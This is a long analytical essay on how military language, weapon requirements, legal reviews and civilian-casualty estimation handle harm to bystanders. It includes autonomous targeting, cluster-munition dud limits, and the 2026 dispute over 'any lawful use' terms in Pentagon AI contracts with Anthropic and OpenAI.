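On October 3, 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's first statement was that the strike "may have resulted in collateral damage to a nearby medical facility". "Collateral damage" is the standard example of a euphemism. It was also wrong here by the military's own definition, which is incidental harm from an attack on a military target. The crew had been firing at the hospital itself, which they mistook for another building.

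A softened term can be as exact as the plain one it replaces. Cohn notes that in 1984 the State Department stopped using the word "killing" in its human rights reports on allied countries and replaced it with "unlawful or arbitrary deprivation of life". Few people would picture a corpse when they read the new phrase, but it resembles the wording of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It can also cover the death of a prisoner whom guards leave to die of thirst, which "killing" might not.

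Abstract nouns work differently, by turning an action into a thing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the example of writing "The destruction occurred" when the army destroyed something. "Effects" is a useful military noun of this kind. US doctrine defines "fires" as the use of weapons or other actions to create lethal or nonlethal effects on a target. An effect can be a dead soldier, a jammed radio or a blocked road, so planners can compare a missile with a jammer before choosing between them. But a drafter can also ask for a warhead with selectable effects, as Drone Dominance officials did, without specifying who or what it will affect.

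A noun that looks neutral may still influence its readers. Hauser and Schwarz (2023) review evidence that words take on connotations from the words around them. People were more likely to think "endocrination", an invented medical outcome, was bad if a text said that something "caused" it rather than "produced" it. The word "effects" may have different connotations for an officer who usually reads it in planning documents than for someone whose village has been shelled.

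An agentless sentence leaves out who acted. Two days after the Kunduz attack, General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told reporters that "several civilians were accidentally struck". Police departments use the same construction. In 2021 a Los Angeles police officer fired a bullet that went through a wall and killed a 14-year-old girl in a dressing room. The department wrote that officers had found a victim "who was struck by gunfire".

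Requirements rarely use passive sentences that leave out who acts. "The sensor shall detect a main battle tank" is an active sentence, but its subject is a machine. It mentions neither the officer who chose the detection range nor the commander who will switch the weapon on. The military's safety standard, however, defines a mishap without reference to who causes it. This probably helps third parties, because an engineer can list a hazard without first deciding who would be to blame.

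Some categories include people only by negation, such as "non-adversary personnel" in the old JCIDS manual and "non-targets" in Directive 3000.09. Negation can protect people by leaving no gaps. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of fighters, so nobody falls between the two groups. But negative categories are hard for engineers to use when they build or test a system. They can collect pictures of buses and ambulances, but almost anyone could be a "non-adversary". A drafter can keep the negative definition for its coverage and add a list of the people and vehicles that testers must put on the range.

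### Does the wording change people's judgment?

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies totaling 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements that described someone's actions in either agreeable or disagreeable terms. *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) gives the example of Emily, who works either "at a meat processing plant" or "at a slaughterhouse". Participants judged actions more favorably when the term was agreeable, such as "neutralizing" instead of "killing". They also rated both versions as largely honest, and thought better of a speaker who used a euphemism than of one who lied.

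In the last of the four studies, some participants also received facts about the event. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), a thesis covering eight experiments and 4,828 people, reports that knowing more about an action weakened the effect of the wording but did not remove it. *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* (Stanley and Neck, 2025) reports a similar result for bribery and fraud, with 3,081 participants. Euphemisms made the offenses seem less serious and reduced people's wish to punish them, and prompting participants to translate the euphemisms into plain terms only partly reversed this.

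*Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. Its 38 participants rated stories from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.09 for violations described in plain words, 3.61 for violations described with euphemisms, and 0.74 for harmless versions of the same stories. The euphemisms therefore moved ratings about a seventh of the way from the plain violation toward the harmless version. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking shifted no less than others, although 38 people is a small sample for detecting such a difference.

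Some of that shift may have been reasonable. In one pair of stories, a blood donor either lies to a doctor about his HIV status or "conceals" it. He can conceal it by staying silent, which many people consider less serious than lying. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that responding to a speaker's choice of words is often rational, because the choice carries information. A reader who judges "collateral damage" less harshly than "massacre" may have understood that the attacker was aiming at something else.

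The evidence on agentless sentences comes from wording closer to what officials use. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) showed 2,402 people a news story about a real police killing. The headline was either "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man on Friday night" or one of three vaguer versions, the vaguest of which said the man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The vaguer the wording, the less responsible participants held the officer and the lighter the penalties they wanted. This effect was smaller when the story mentioned that the man was reportedly armed.

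Moreno-Medina and colleagues also analyzed US television news from 2013 to 2019 and found at least one such construction in 35.6 percent of stories about police killings, against 28.8 percent of stories about other homicides. Coverage tended to be vaguer when the police department's own statement was vague, which suggests that journalists carry over wording from the documents they rely on. Subcontractors who copy phrases from a capability document might do the same, though they could differ because they have to build something that works from those phrases.

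Euphemisms don't always work. *“Special needs” Is an Ineffective Euphemism* reports that "special needs", a phrase people adopted to avoid the word "disability", left readers with a more negative impression than "disability" did. A euphemism can lose its softness as people learn what it stands for. After decades of news reports about civilian deaths, "collateral damage" may sound worse to the public than to a targeting officer.

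None of these experiments tested engineers or procurement staff. The participants were mostly judging a stranger's behavior, in a single sitting, with nothing at stake. People who write requirements work on a text for months, have to defend it to colleagues, and know far more about the equipment than the participants did. Flusberg and colleagues report that framing effects often shrink or disappear when people have to explain their reasoning before they decide, so a formal review might protect against soft wording. But the effect in Walker's experiments weakened when participants knew more about the action itself, and a warhead specialist who understands the fuze may still know very little about who lives near the target.

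Researchers could test the effects of euphemism and omission directly by asking experienced drafters to set the maximum error rate for a target recognizer, with some reading about "collateral damage" and others about "civilian deaths". A third group would get a draft that doesn't mention bystanders, and the researchers would count how many of them added a limit of their own. If the two wordings led to similar limits but hardly anyone in the third group added one, omission would be the bigger problem.

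### What technical terms are good for

Soldiers and engineers have good reasons for using words that outsiders find cold. In Walker's experiments, "neutralize" is a euphemism for "kill," but in US artillery manuals it has long had a separate meaning. Neutralizing a unit means knocking it out of action temporarily, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 10 percent casualties. Destroying it takes about 30 percent. If an officer replaced both words with "kill," the order would be more vivid but less clear, and the gunners might fire more shells than the mission needed.

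Shared definitions let an Army observer direct a Navy aircraft without first having to agree on terms with its pilot. When a word lacks a settled meaning, as "engage" did in the Army's ATLAS notice, engineers and the public can read it in opposite ways.

Some terms also have duties attached to them. Military staffs have an estimation method, tables of weapon effects and rules about which commander may approve which level of risk for "collateral damage", but not for "tragedy" or "slaughter". Gorodnicheva and colleagues treat "collateral damage" as a substitute for "wounded civilian", but the official term also covers a civilian's death and the loss of a house or a power line. A drafter who wanted to limit all of that harm would need a term at least as broad.

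This defense works for a defined term that refers to something countable. It is weaker for "effects", a term so broad that a requirement using it alone limits nothing. It also doesn't address Cohn's objection. She learned the experts' vocabulary and thought it worth learning, but objected that they regarded questions about human lives as outside their field, and a precise glossary can still omit those questions.

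### Plain words and missing people

The department's language became blunter in 2025, but harm to third parties did not become easier to see, which suggests that euphemism is not the main problem. When the department took the name Department of War that September, Hegseth promised, "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality. Violent effect, not politically correct." The 2018 National Defense Strategy had already called for a "more lethal" force, but Hegseth made lethality a slogan. Orwell's criticism of euphemism hardly applies to him, because he said openly what weapons are for.

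The Drone Dominance request plainly lists people among the targets but does not mention civilians. Hegseth and Feinberg's order on requirements, written in ordinary bureaucratic prose, does not mention them either. Directive 3000.09 uses some of the mildest vocabulary, including "unintended engagement", but it is the only one of the three that deals with attacks on the wrong people. The tone of these documents does not indicate whether they consider people other than the intended targets. Three documents are too few to establish a rule, and a short solicitation has less room for safeguards than a policy directive.

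Four versions of an invented requirement show why tone and content can come apart:

| | Bystanders left out | Bystanders counted |
|---|---|---|
| Soft wording | The munition shall achieve the required effect on personnel in 90 percent of engagements. | The same, with collateral casualties in no more than 1 percent of engagements. |
| Plain wording | The drone shall kill the soldier it attacks 9 times in 10. | The same, and it shall kill or wound civilians in no more than 1 attack in 100. |

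Either line in the left-hand column would lead a team to build much the same drone. The two lines on the right would also lead to much the same drone as each other, but it would probably have a smaller warhead or a better way of checking its target than the drone built from the left-hand column. The difference would be sharpest in software. An optimizer produces the same result whether a programmer names a variable "collateral" or "dead_children", but if no variable represents the children, their deaths don't affect the result.

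The wording could still affect the people who decide whether to include the second clause. An official might sign a 1 percent limit on "collateral casualties" without much thought, but hesitate and ask for a stricter figure if the clause said that one attack in a hundred may kill or wound civilians. Plain wording could also lead officials to delete the clause, since few want to sign their names to an accepted number of dead civilians and deletion is the easiest way to avoid it. An institution may sometimes be willing to write the limit down only if the term is mild.

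Euphemism may also lead to omission at an earlier stage. A drafter who has spent years writing about "effects on targets" may never think of civilians near the target, and so write nothing about them, even in euphemisms. Reviewers can find a euphemism by searching the text for it, but they will notice a missing limit on civilian casualties only if they already know it should be there.

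## How far the law of war fills the gap

Many officers and military lawyers would reply that most requirements omit a limit on civilian casualties because a specification describes a weapon's capabilities, and how troops may use the weapon is governed by the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders.

This defense is strongest on proportionality, because whether civilian harm is excessive depends on what the attack would achieve. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city can justify more risk to civilians than destroying a parked truck. If a drafter set one casualty limit for both attacks, it would be too loose for the truck or too strict for the launcher, and people in the city could die if the limit prevented the strike on the launcher. The commander knows which attack it is, has a lawyer to consult, and can face a court-martial for a reckless decision.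 The Defense Department's law of war manual applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons, stating that the rules on attacks impose duties on people, not on weapons.

This is a good account of who should decide, but it protects the people on a bus only if someone makes each judgment about that bus, knows enough to make it well, and has a weapon that can carry out the decision.

### What a weapons review asks

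Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military lawyers have reviewed new weapons since the 1970s under Defense Department rules. The main ones today are Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, and Directive 2311.01, on the law of war. Directive 3000.09 repeats the duty for autonomous weapons. Lawyers in the service buying the weapon normally conduct these reviews and seldom publish the results.

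American reviewers ask a short list of questions:

- Does a treaty or customary rule ban this kind of weapon outright, as with poison or blinding lasers?
- Would its intended use cause fighters suffering that serves no military purpose?
- Is it inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could use it consistently with distinction and proportionality?
- If it is lawful, do special rules restrict its use, as with incendiary bombs near civilians?

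The question about indiscriminate weapons matters most to bystanders, but it rules out few weapons. A classic example of one it does rule out is the bomb-carrying balloons that Japan released in 1944 and 1945 to drift across the Pacific, because nobody could aim them at anything. The target recognizer on the busy road is far less indiscriminate. Two thirds of the targets it declares there are civilian, but in a desert with no civilian traffic it would declare only military vehicles, so the weapon has a lawful use and can pass.

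Both tunings of the recognizer can pass legal review for the same reason, even though the one that detects 95 percent of military vehicles makes about 20 times as many mistakes on that road. Reviewers compare each weapon with a legal standard, not with another design, so a service could buy the more harmful version even if its lawyers did their review correctly.

The duty of precaution requires people who plan an attack to compare weapons, but they can choose only from what their side has available. If the service bought only the 95 percent tuning, the commander cannot pick the safer tuning. Most lawyers do not read the law as requiring a state to buy the less harmful weapon.

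A thorough review can still do a lot. Lawyers can approve a weapon on conditions, and with good test data they could make those conditions precise. For the recognizer tuned to 95 percent, they could forbid its use unless at least 1 vehicle in 6 is military. Precision would then be

> (1/6 × 0.95) ÷ (1/6 × 0.95 + 5/6 × 0.02) ≈ 90 percent

instead of 32 percent. The commander would need to know the traffic to follow that rule, but it would keep the weapon off the busy road.

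The lawyers depend on testers for those figures. Courtney found that each service's test authority sets its own standards for how much evidence about an AI system is enough, including sample sizes and valid statistical methods. Lawyers in two services could therefore approve the same software on very different evidence.

Software also changes after the review. Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI commits the country to an Article 36 review when it acquires a system, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site. The article proposes rules for when lawyers must review targeting software again after engineers retrain or replace its model. It covers software that recommends targets to a person, much of which falls outside Directive 3000.09. If a new model arrived every month, as Hegseth's 30-day rule might allow, and each review took three months,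 the lawyers would always be about three versions behind.

### Estimating civilian casualties

Before a planned strike, American staff estimate the harm to civilians with a method that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a separate instruction. They start with the target's location, the buildings around it, and the weapon's warhead, fuze and accuracy. Then they work through up to five levels:

| Level | What the staff ask |
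|---|---|
| 1 | Is this a valid target, and are there civilians or protected buildings nearby? |
| 2 | Would a broad class of weapons, such as guided bombs, keep the danger area clear of them? |
| 3 | Would one particular weapon do so? |
| 4 | Would a different fuze, aim point or direction of attack help? |
| 5 | If civilians are still in danger, how many casualties should the commander expect? |

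The staff can stop once a level shows that the danger area contains no civilians or civilian buildings. If they reach the last level, they use tables of how many people normally occupy each kind of building by day and by night. In simplified form:

> expected casualties = affected area × people per unit of area × chance that each person is killed or wounded

Suppose an attack would affect 200 square meters of a house. The house has 4 people per 100 square meters at night and 1 during the day, and each person in the affected area has a 50 percent chance of being injured or killed. The estimate is 4 casualties at night and 1 during the day, so the commander has a good reason to wait until morning.

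The estimate of civilian casualties also determines who must approve a strike. For years American commanders used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which they needed a higher authority's approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to The New York Times, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. In 2016 USA Today reported that commanders fighting the Islamic State could accept up to 10 civilian casualties in some areas. The military has reportedly stopped using the term, though riskier strikes still need more senior approval.

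A strike that would kill four civilians for a trivial gain is unlawful even when the cut-off value is five, because the cut-off is not a legal limit. In practice, the cut-off can still act as an allowance for harm below it, like the limit on injuries in the interceptor example, because an estimate of four attracts less attention than an estimate of six. The cut-off also applies to each strike separately, so a hundred strikes with an estimate of four each could harm 400 people without any strike reaching a higher commander.

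The method is known to leave out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions such as a fuel tank catching fire, and passersby. A 2012 version drew the edge of the danger area roughly where a standing person's risk of serious injury falls below 10 percent. If 40 people stand outside that edge at a risk of 5 percent each, the attack will seriously injure two of them on average, but the estimate will include none of these injuries.

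The formula's largest gap is that it assumes the target is what the staff think it is. Gregory McNeal, a law professor who studied the process, reported military figures in which less than 1 percent of planned strikes that followed it harmed civilians. Of the strikes that did, about 70 percent involved a failure to identify the target correctly, 22 percent a malfunction, and only 8 percent a death that the commander had foreseen and accepted. The last figure may be low partly because estimation works. But the formula does nothing to prevent misidentification, which is the most common cause and the one that the recognizer's error rate measures.

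The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal found far more harm when they investigated 103 coalition airstrikes on the ground in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017). About one in five strikes had killed civilians, a rate more than 31 times what the coalition acknowledged. This suggests that a military can overrate its estimates if it rarely visits the places it has bombed. It does not refute McNeal's figures, because the sample came from a different war and was not limited to carefully planned strikes.

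### When software selects the target

The method for estimating casualties requires a location, but a commander who releases an autonomous weapon to search an area doesn't yet know where it will attack. Suppose a tank is equally likely to be at any of ten places in a valley. Nine are open fields, where an attack would hurt nobody, and one is beside a market, where it would kill or wound 20 people. The commander may accept up to 5 casualties without asking a superior.

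If scouts find the tank beside the market, the staff estimate 20 casualties and refer the decision upward. If the commander sends an autonomous weapon to search the whole valley, the average estimate is 20 ÷ 10 = 2, well under the limit. The weapon may then attack beside the market without any senior officer having considered that attack. The commander could prevent this by drawing a boundary around the market, but the weapon probably can't accept one unless somebody wrote that into the requirement.

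The ordinary estimate of civilian harm also assumes that the target is military, so it leaves out the people in a civilian vehicle attacked by mistake. On the busy road, about 68 percent of declared targets are civilian vehicles. If each carries two people and nobody else is nearby, the ordinary estimate for every attack is zero, but the true average is 0.68 × 2, or about 1.4 civilians per attack. A commander can work this out only if testers have measured the software's errors in similar traffic.

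Moving target selection into software changes each of the judgments that the defense of current practice relies on:

| Judgment | When a commander picks the target | When software picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a military target? | A person examines this object | Engineers settled what counts as a match months earlier |
| How many bystanders might it harm? | Staff estimate for a known place | Staff estimate for a whole area, unless the software has a population map |
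| Is that excessive? | The commander weighs it against this target's value | The commander weighs likely attacks in advance |
| Would another weapon do less harm? | The commander can still switch | The commander can switch only before launch |
| Should the attack stop? | The crew can call it off until late in the attack | Someone must still have a link, or the software must detect the change |

Commanders have always faced some of this uncertainty. A gunner who fires at a point on a map can't see who walks into the field before the shell lands, and a torpedo can follow the wrong ship. But the shell lands near a chosen point within a minute or so, while a searching weapon may select from hundreds of objects over several hours. Its commander must judge many more possible attacks and rely on engineers for most of the detail.

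Software can also be better than a person at some of these tasks. A recognizer doesn't get tired or frightened, and one that mislabels 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 might make fewer mistakes than a gunner under fire. The law of war doesn't require anyone to build a recognizer that accurate, but it forbids a commander to use an inaccurate one where it would cause unlawful harm, so the commander must know how accurate it is.

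Keeping a person in the decision helps less when that person has little time or information. In a hypothetical case from The Cove, an ally's AI system gives an Australian commander a strike recommendation with 0.94 confidence. The commander has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Neither built the system or can fully audit it.

A score like that can be badly misleading. Suppose it came from a vehicle recognizer that engineers had calibrated on a test range with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. There, 0.94 means odds of about 16 to 1 that the vehicle is military. On a road with 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, the same score means odds of about 16 to 99, or a 14 percent chance. A commander who knew this would probably refuse.

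The Cove suggests that a legal officer ask whether the target looks lawful based on evidence independent of the AI, where the data behind the AI's recommendation came from, and whether engineers have recently updated the model. A commander can use those answers only if the program office asked the supplier to record them.

Criminal law may not fill the gap after a mistake either. Prosecutors generally have to show that a person meant to attack civilians or recklessly accepted the risk. If a commander reasonably trusts an approved weapon and it kills civilians on a bus, the commander may have committed no crime. The same may be true of the engineers who met the specification and the lawyers who correctly found that the weapon had a lawful use. The state may still be responsible under international law, even if no individual committed a crime.

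### "Any lawful use"

The military acquires general-purpose AI models through contracts that can forbid uses the law permits. These models rarely steer munitions, but they help analyze intelligence and plan operations. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took the order to imply that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

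American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that by January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In negotiations, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute.

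Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. Both bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model.

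On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

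Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misread the statute. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

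On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Under that law, a supply chain risk includes the danger that a person will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions do not matter, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" meant subversion or deceit, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the next supplier would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

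On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing as of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

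The department has meanwhile gone to other suppliers. By September 10 it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, including all the work on Maven, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the department's research, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

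### What OpenAI accepted

The best-documented alternative is OpenAI's contract. The terms quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allow the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, Anthropic wanted to ban certain uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI's terms follow the law and the department's own policy. Neither company's full contract is public.

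OpenAI's clause may exclude very little. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon that selects its own targets can comply with department policy without being excluded by the clause.

The contract also cites the January 2023 version of the directive for its rules on testing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) ask in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* whether citing a dated version would hold the department to the old rules after a revision. The clause on human control gives no date, so if the rewrite Trump ordered in June loosened the policy, the clause might loosen too.

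OpenAI's technical terms could limit weapons more. The company says it will not deploy its models on "edge devices", meaning computers inside equipment such as drones. It also says it will not supply models without safety training, and that it will run classifiers to check that nobody crosses its red lines. A model on a distant server can't guide a drone while its communications are jammed, but it could still help a planner choose the drone's target before takeoff.

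Documents from a lawsuit suggest that the department also wanted a performance measure for obedience. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

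Whatever the final contract contains, the refusal rate has the same flaw as a detection rate without a limit on false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 requests are unlawful, a model that refuses only those 10 has a refusal rate of 0.1 percent, which counts as worse than the zero of a model that obeys every request. A drafter could fix this by counting only refusals of lawful requests.

### Should suppliers set limits of their own?

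The government's argument is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. If five suppliers each wrote their own rules of war, a commander might have to check five sets of terms before acting. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The appeals court's majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model that shuts down during an operation.

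Anthropic's supporters can answer that the law limits what a government may do but doesn't oblige a company to sell it tools for every lawful use. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, when a supplier refuses a sale, the elected government is still free to act using another company's product.

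The two bans also raise different questions. The ban on surveillance rested largely on a view about what the law should forbid, and a critic can fairly say that Congress should decide that. The ban on autonomous warfare rested largely on a claim about reliability, like a missile maker's warning that its fuze fails above a certain temperature. A buyer can test or dispute such a claim, but it would be strange to dismiss the warning because the law allows firing the missile above that temperature.

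A supplier's ban protects third parties only weakly, because the supplier can't see violations and the buyer can replace the supplier within months. An engineering limit in the requirement would be stronger, since testers could check it whichever company won the contract. But "any lawful use" does not by itself create such a limit. If officials remove a supplier's warning about reliability from the contract without putting a tested error rate into the specification, the commander gains only permission to use the system and has less information about its reliability.

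### The Geneva decision

International law could set design standards. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in late October 2026. The same month, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft treaty text by 2028. Governments took up the question in November at a Geneva conference of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

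The convention works by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections to a mandate for a binding treaty. On November 21 the conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes the outcome similarly. According to Bot Mutiny, more than 100 states had pushed for a new law, and a bloc of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year.

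A group of government experts that meets under the convention has a working draft, known as the rolling text, that covers both design and use. Versions from 2024 and 2025 call for human judgment and control suited to the context, and for limits on the types of targets a weapon may attack and on how long, how widely and on what scale it may operate. They also cover legal reviews and testing. But the draft sets no maximum rate for mistaking civilians for targets, and states can meet some of its limits through either engineering or orders. For example, a state could order operators to keep a weapon within one valley, or require engineers to build a weapon that stops at the valley's boundary. The order is cheaper, but it protects a neighboring town only if the weapon can recognize that boundary.

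## Attempts to write civilian harm into requirements

The rolling text sets no number for harm to civilians, but American officials once set one for a single kind of weapon, the cluster munition. This is a rocket, shell or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Submunitions that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy on cluster munitions and "unintended harm to civilians". It required American forces, after 2018, to use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded.

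### The 1 percent limit

The 1 percent limit would have greatly reduced the number of duds left by the M26, a Cold War artillery rocket. A launcher fires twelve of them, each with 644 submunitions, so a full salvo scatters 7,728. In 2000 the Pentagon told Congress that about 16 percent of the M26's submunitions failed, which comes to about 1,236 duds per salvo. A 1 percent failure rate would leave about 77.

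The limit was a rate, so it did not cap the total number of duds. Ten launchers firing compliant rockets would still leave about 770. Gates also applied the limit only to submunitions that failed "after arming". If 100 of 1,000 submunitions never arm and 9 of the other 900 arm but don't explode, the munition complies with a dud rate of 1 percent but leaves 109 unexploded submunitions. Unarmed submunitions are usually less dangerous, but a child who finds one can't tell whether it is armed.

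Duds were an unusually easy harm to measure because they stay on the ground, where testers can count them. To show with 95 percent confidence that the dud rate is no higher than 1 percent, testers need to fire about 300 submunitions without a dud, less than half the load of one M26 rocket. The buyer also has its own reasons to want fewer duds, since a submunition that doesn't explode doesn't hurt the enemy and may hurt the buyer's own soldiers as they advance. In the 1991 Gulf War, American duds caused at least 80 American casualties.

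The harder problem was that dud rates depend on where they are measured. Manufacturers have claimed rates of 2 to 5 percent, while clearance teams often report 10 to 30 percent. Tests usually take place on firm, open ground with munitions in good condition. In war, submunitions land in mud, snow and trees, sometimes after decades in storage, and the impact may be too soft to trigger the fuze. Israel's M85 submunition, which had a self-destruct fuze, had a dud rate of around 1 percent or lower in tests. Specialists who examined strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war estimated a rate closer to 10 percent. Gates had tried to address this problem by applying the limit "across the range of intended operational environments", but that requirement protects civilians in muddy areas only if the tests include mud.

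One response to the limit on dud submunitions was to stop using submunitions. For its newer guided rockets, the Army replaced them with a single warhead that throws out about 180,000 tungsten fragments. This warhead leaves no dud submunitions behind, but the limit did not restrict whom the fragments hit.

The other response, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, came closer to an autonomous weapon. This air-dropped bomb releases 40 disks that scan the ground for vehicles, partly by their heat, and fire at what they find. Disks that find nothing are meant to destroy or disable themselves. The maker, Textron, said the weapon met the 1 percent standard, though investigators later found unexploded disks in Yemen. A disk that fired at a warm bus would count as a success under the dud limit because it had exploded.

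### Why the limit was dropped

In November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) calls this essentially a reversal. Commanders may now use munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded "in extreme situations to meet immediate warfighting demands". The department will keep its old stock until it has "enhanced and more reliable munitions", and has no deadline for replacing it.

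Shanahan argued that the department did not yet have enough replacements and might need to stop large formations quickly in a war in Korea. Officials also argued that giving up cluster munitions could raise both civilian and military casualties, because commanders might have to fire many more large warheads to cover the same area. That is possible in some battles, but the department could have tested the claim by comparing the total casualties expected from each kind of attack, including those from duds in later years.

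The 1 percent figure still applies to new purchases, though submunitions with features that limit the danger from duds can qualify under an alternative. A new 155mm shell, the XM1208, carries nine larger submunitions instead of the dozens in older shells, and the Army says it meets the standard. In September 2025 the department reportedly signed a $210 million contract for cluster shells with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company.

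The United States announced transfers of cluster munitions from its old stock to Ukraine in July and September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon said the shells it had chosen had a dud rate of no more than 2.35 percent, more than twice the figure in the 2008 policy. The case for sending them is stronger than it would be for an attack abroad, because Ukraine's government had asked for them and would use them on its own land.

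The limit on use failed even though it set a clear number, required only a simple count and gave ten years' notice. Because it was only a department policy, a deputy secretary could remove it with a memo when the replacements were late.

### The civilian harm plan

A broader attempt began in August 2022, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. According to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023), the plan was meant to create new institutions and processes to reduce civilian harm during operations. In December 2023, Austin made much of the plan standing policy through Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023).

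Most of the plan concerned how forces fight. Commands were to get specialists who understand the local population, and "red teams" to challenge a target's identification before a strike. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect lessons and help the commands apply them. The clearest instruction about buying weapons came earlier, in 2016, when President Obama ordered agencies to develop and acquire weapons that "further enable the discriminate use of force", but his order set no measure of discrimination and no minimum.

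The plan could still have helped people who write requirements, because they need facts that only operations produce. If records showed that crews kept mistaking farm trucks for rocket launchers, a drafter could require testers to put farm trucks on the range. The center could also have sent someone to ask for that test. Neither the records nor the request would have guaranteed a requirement, but both would have made it harder to excuse leaving one out as an oversight.

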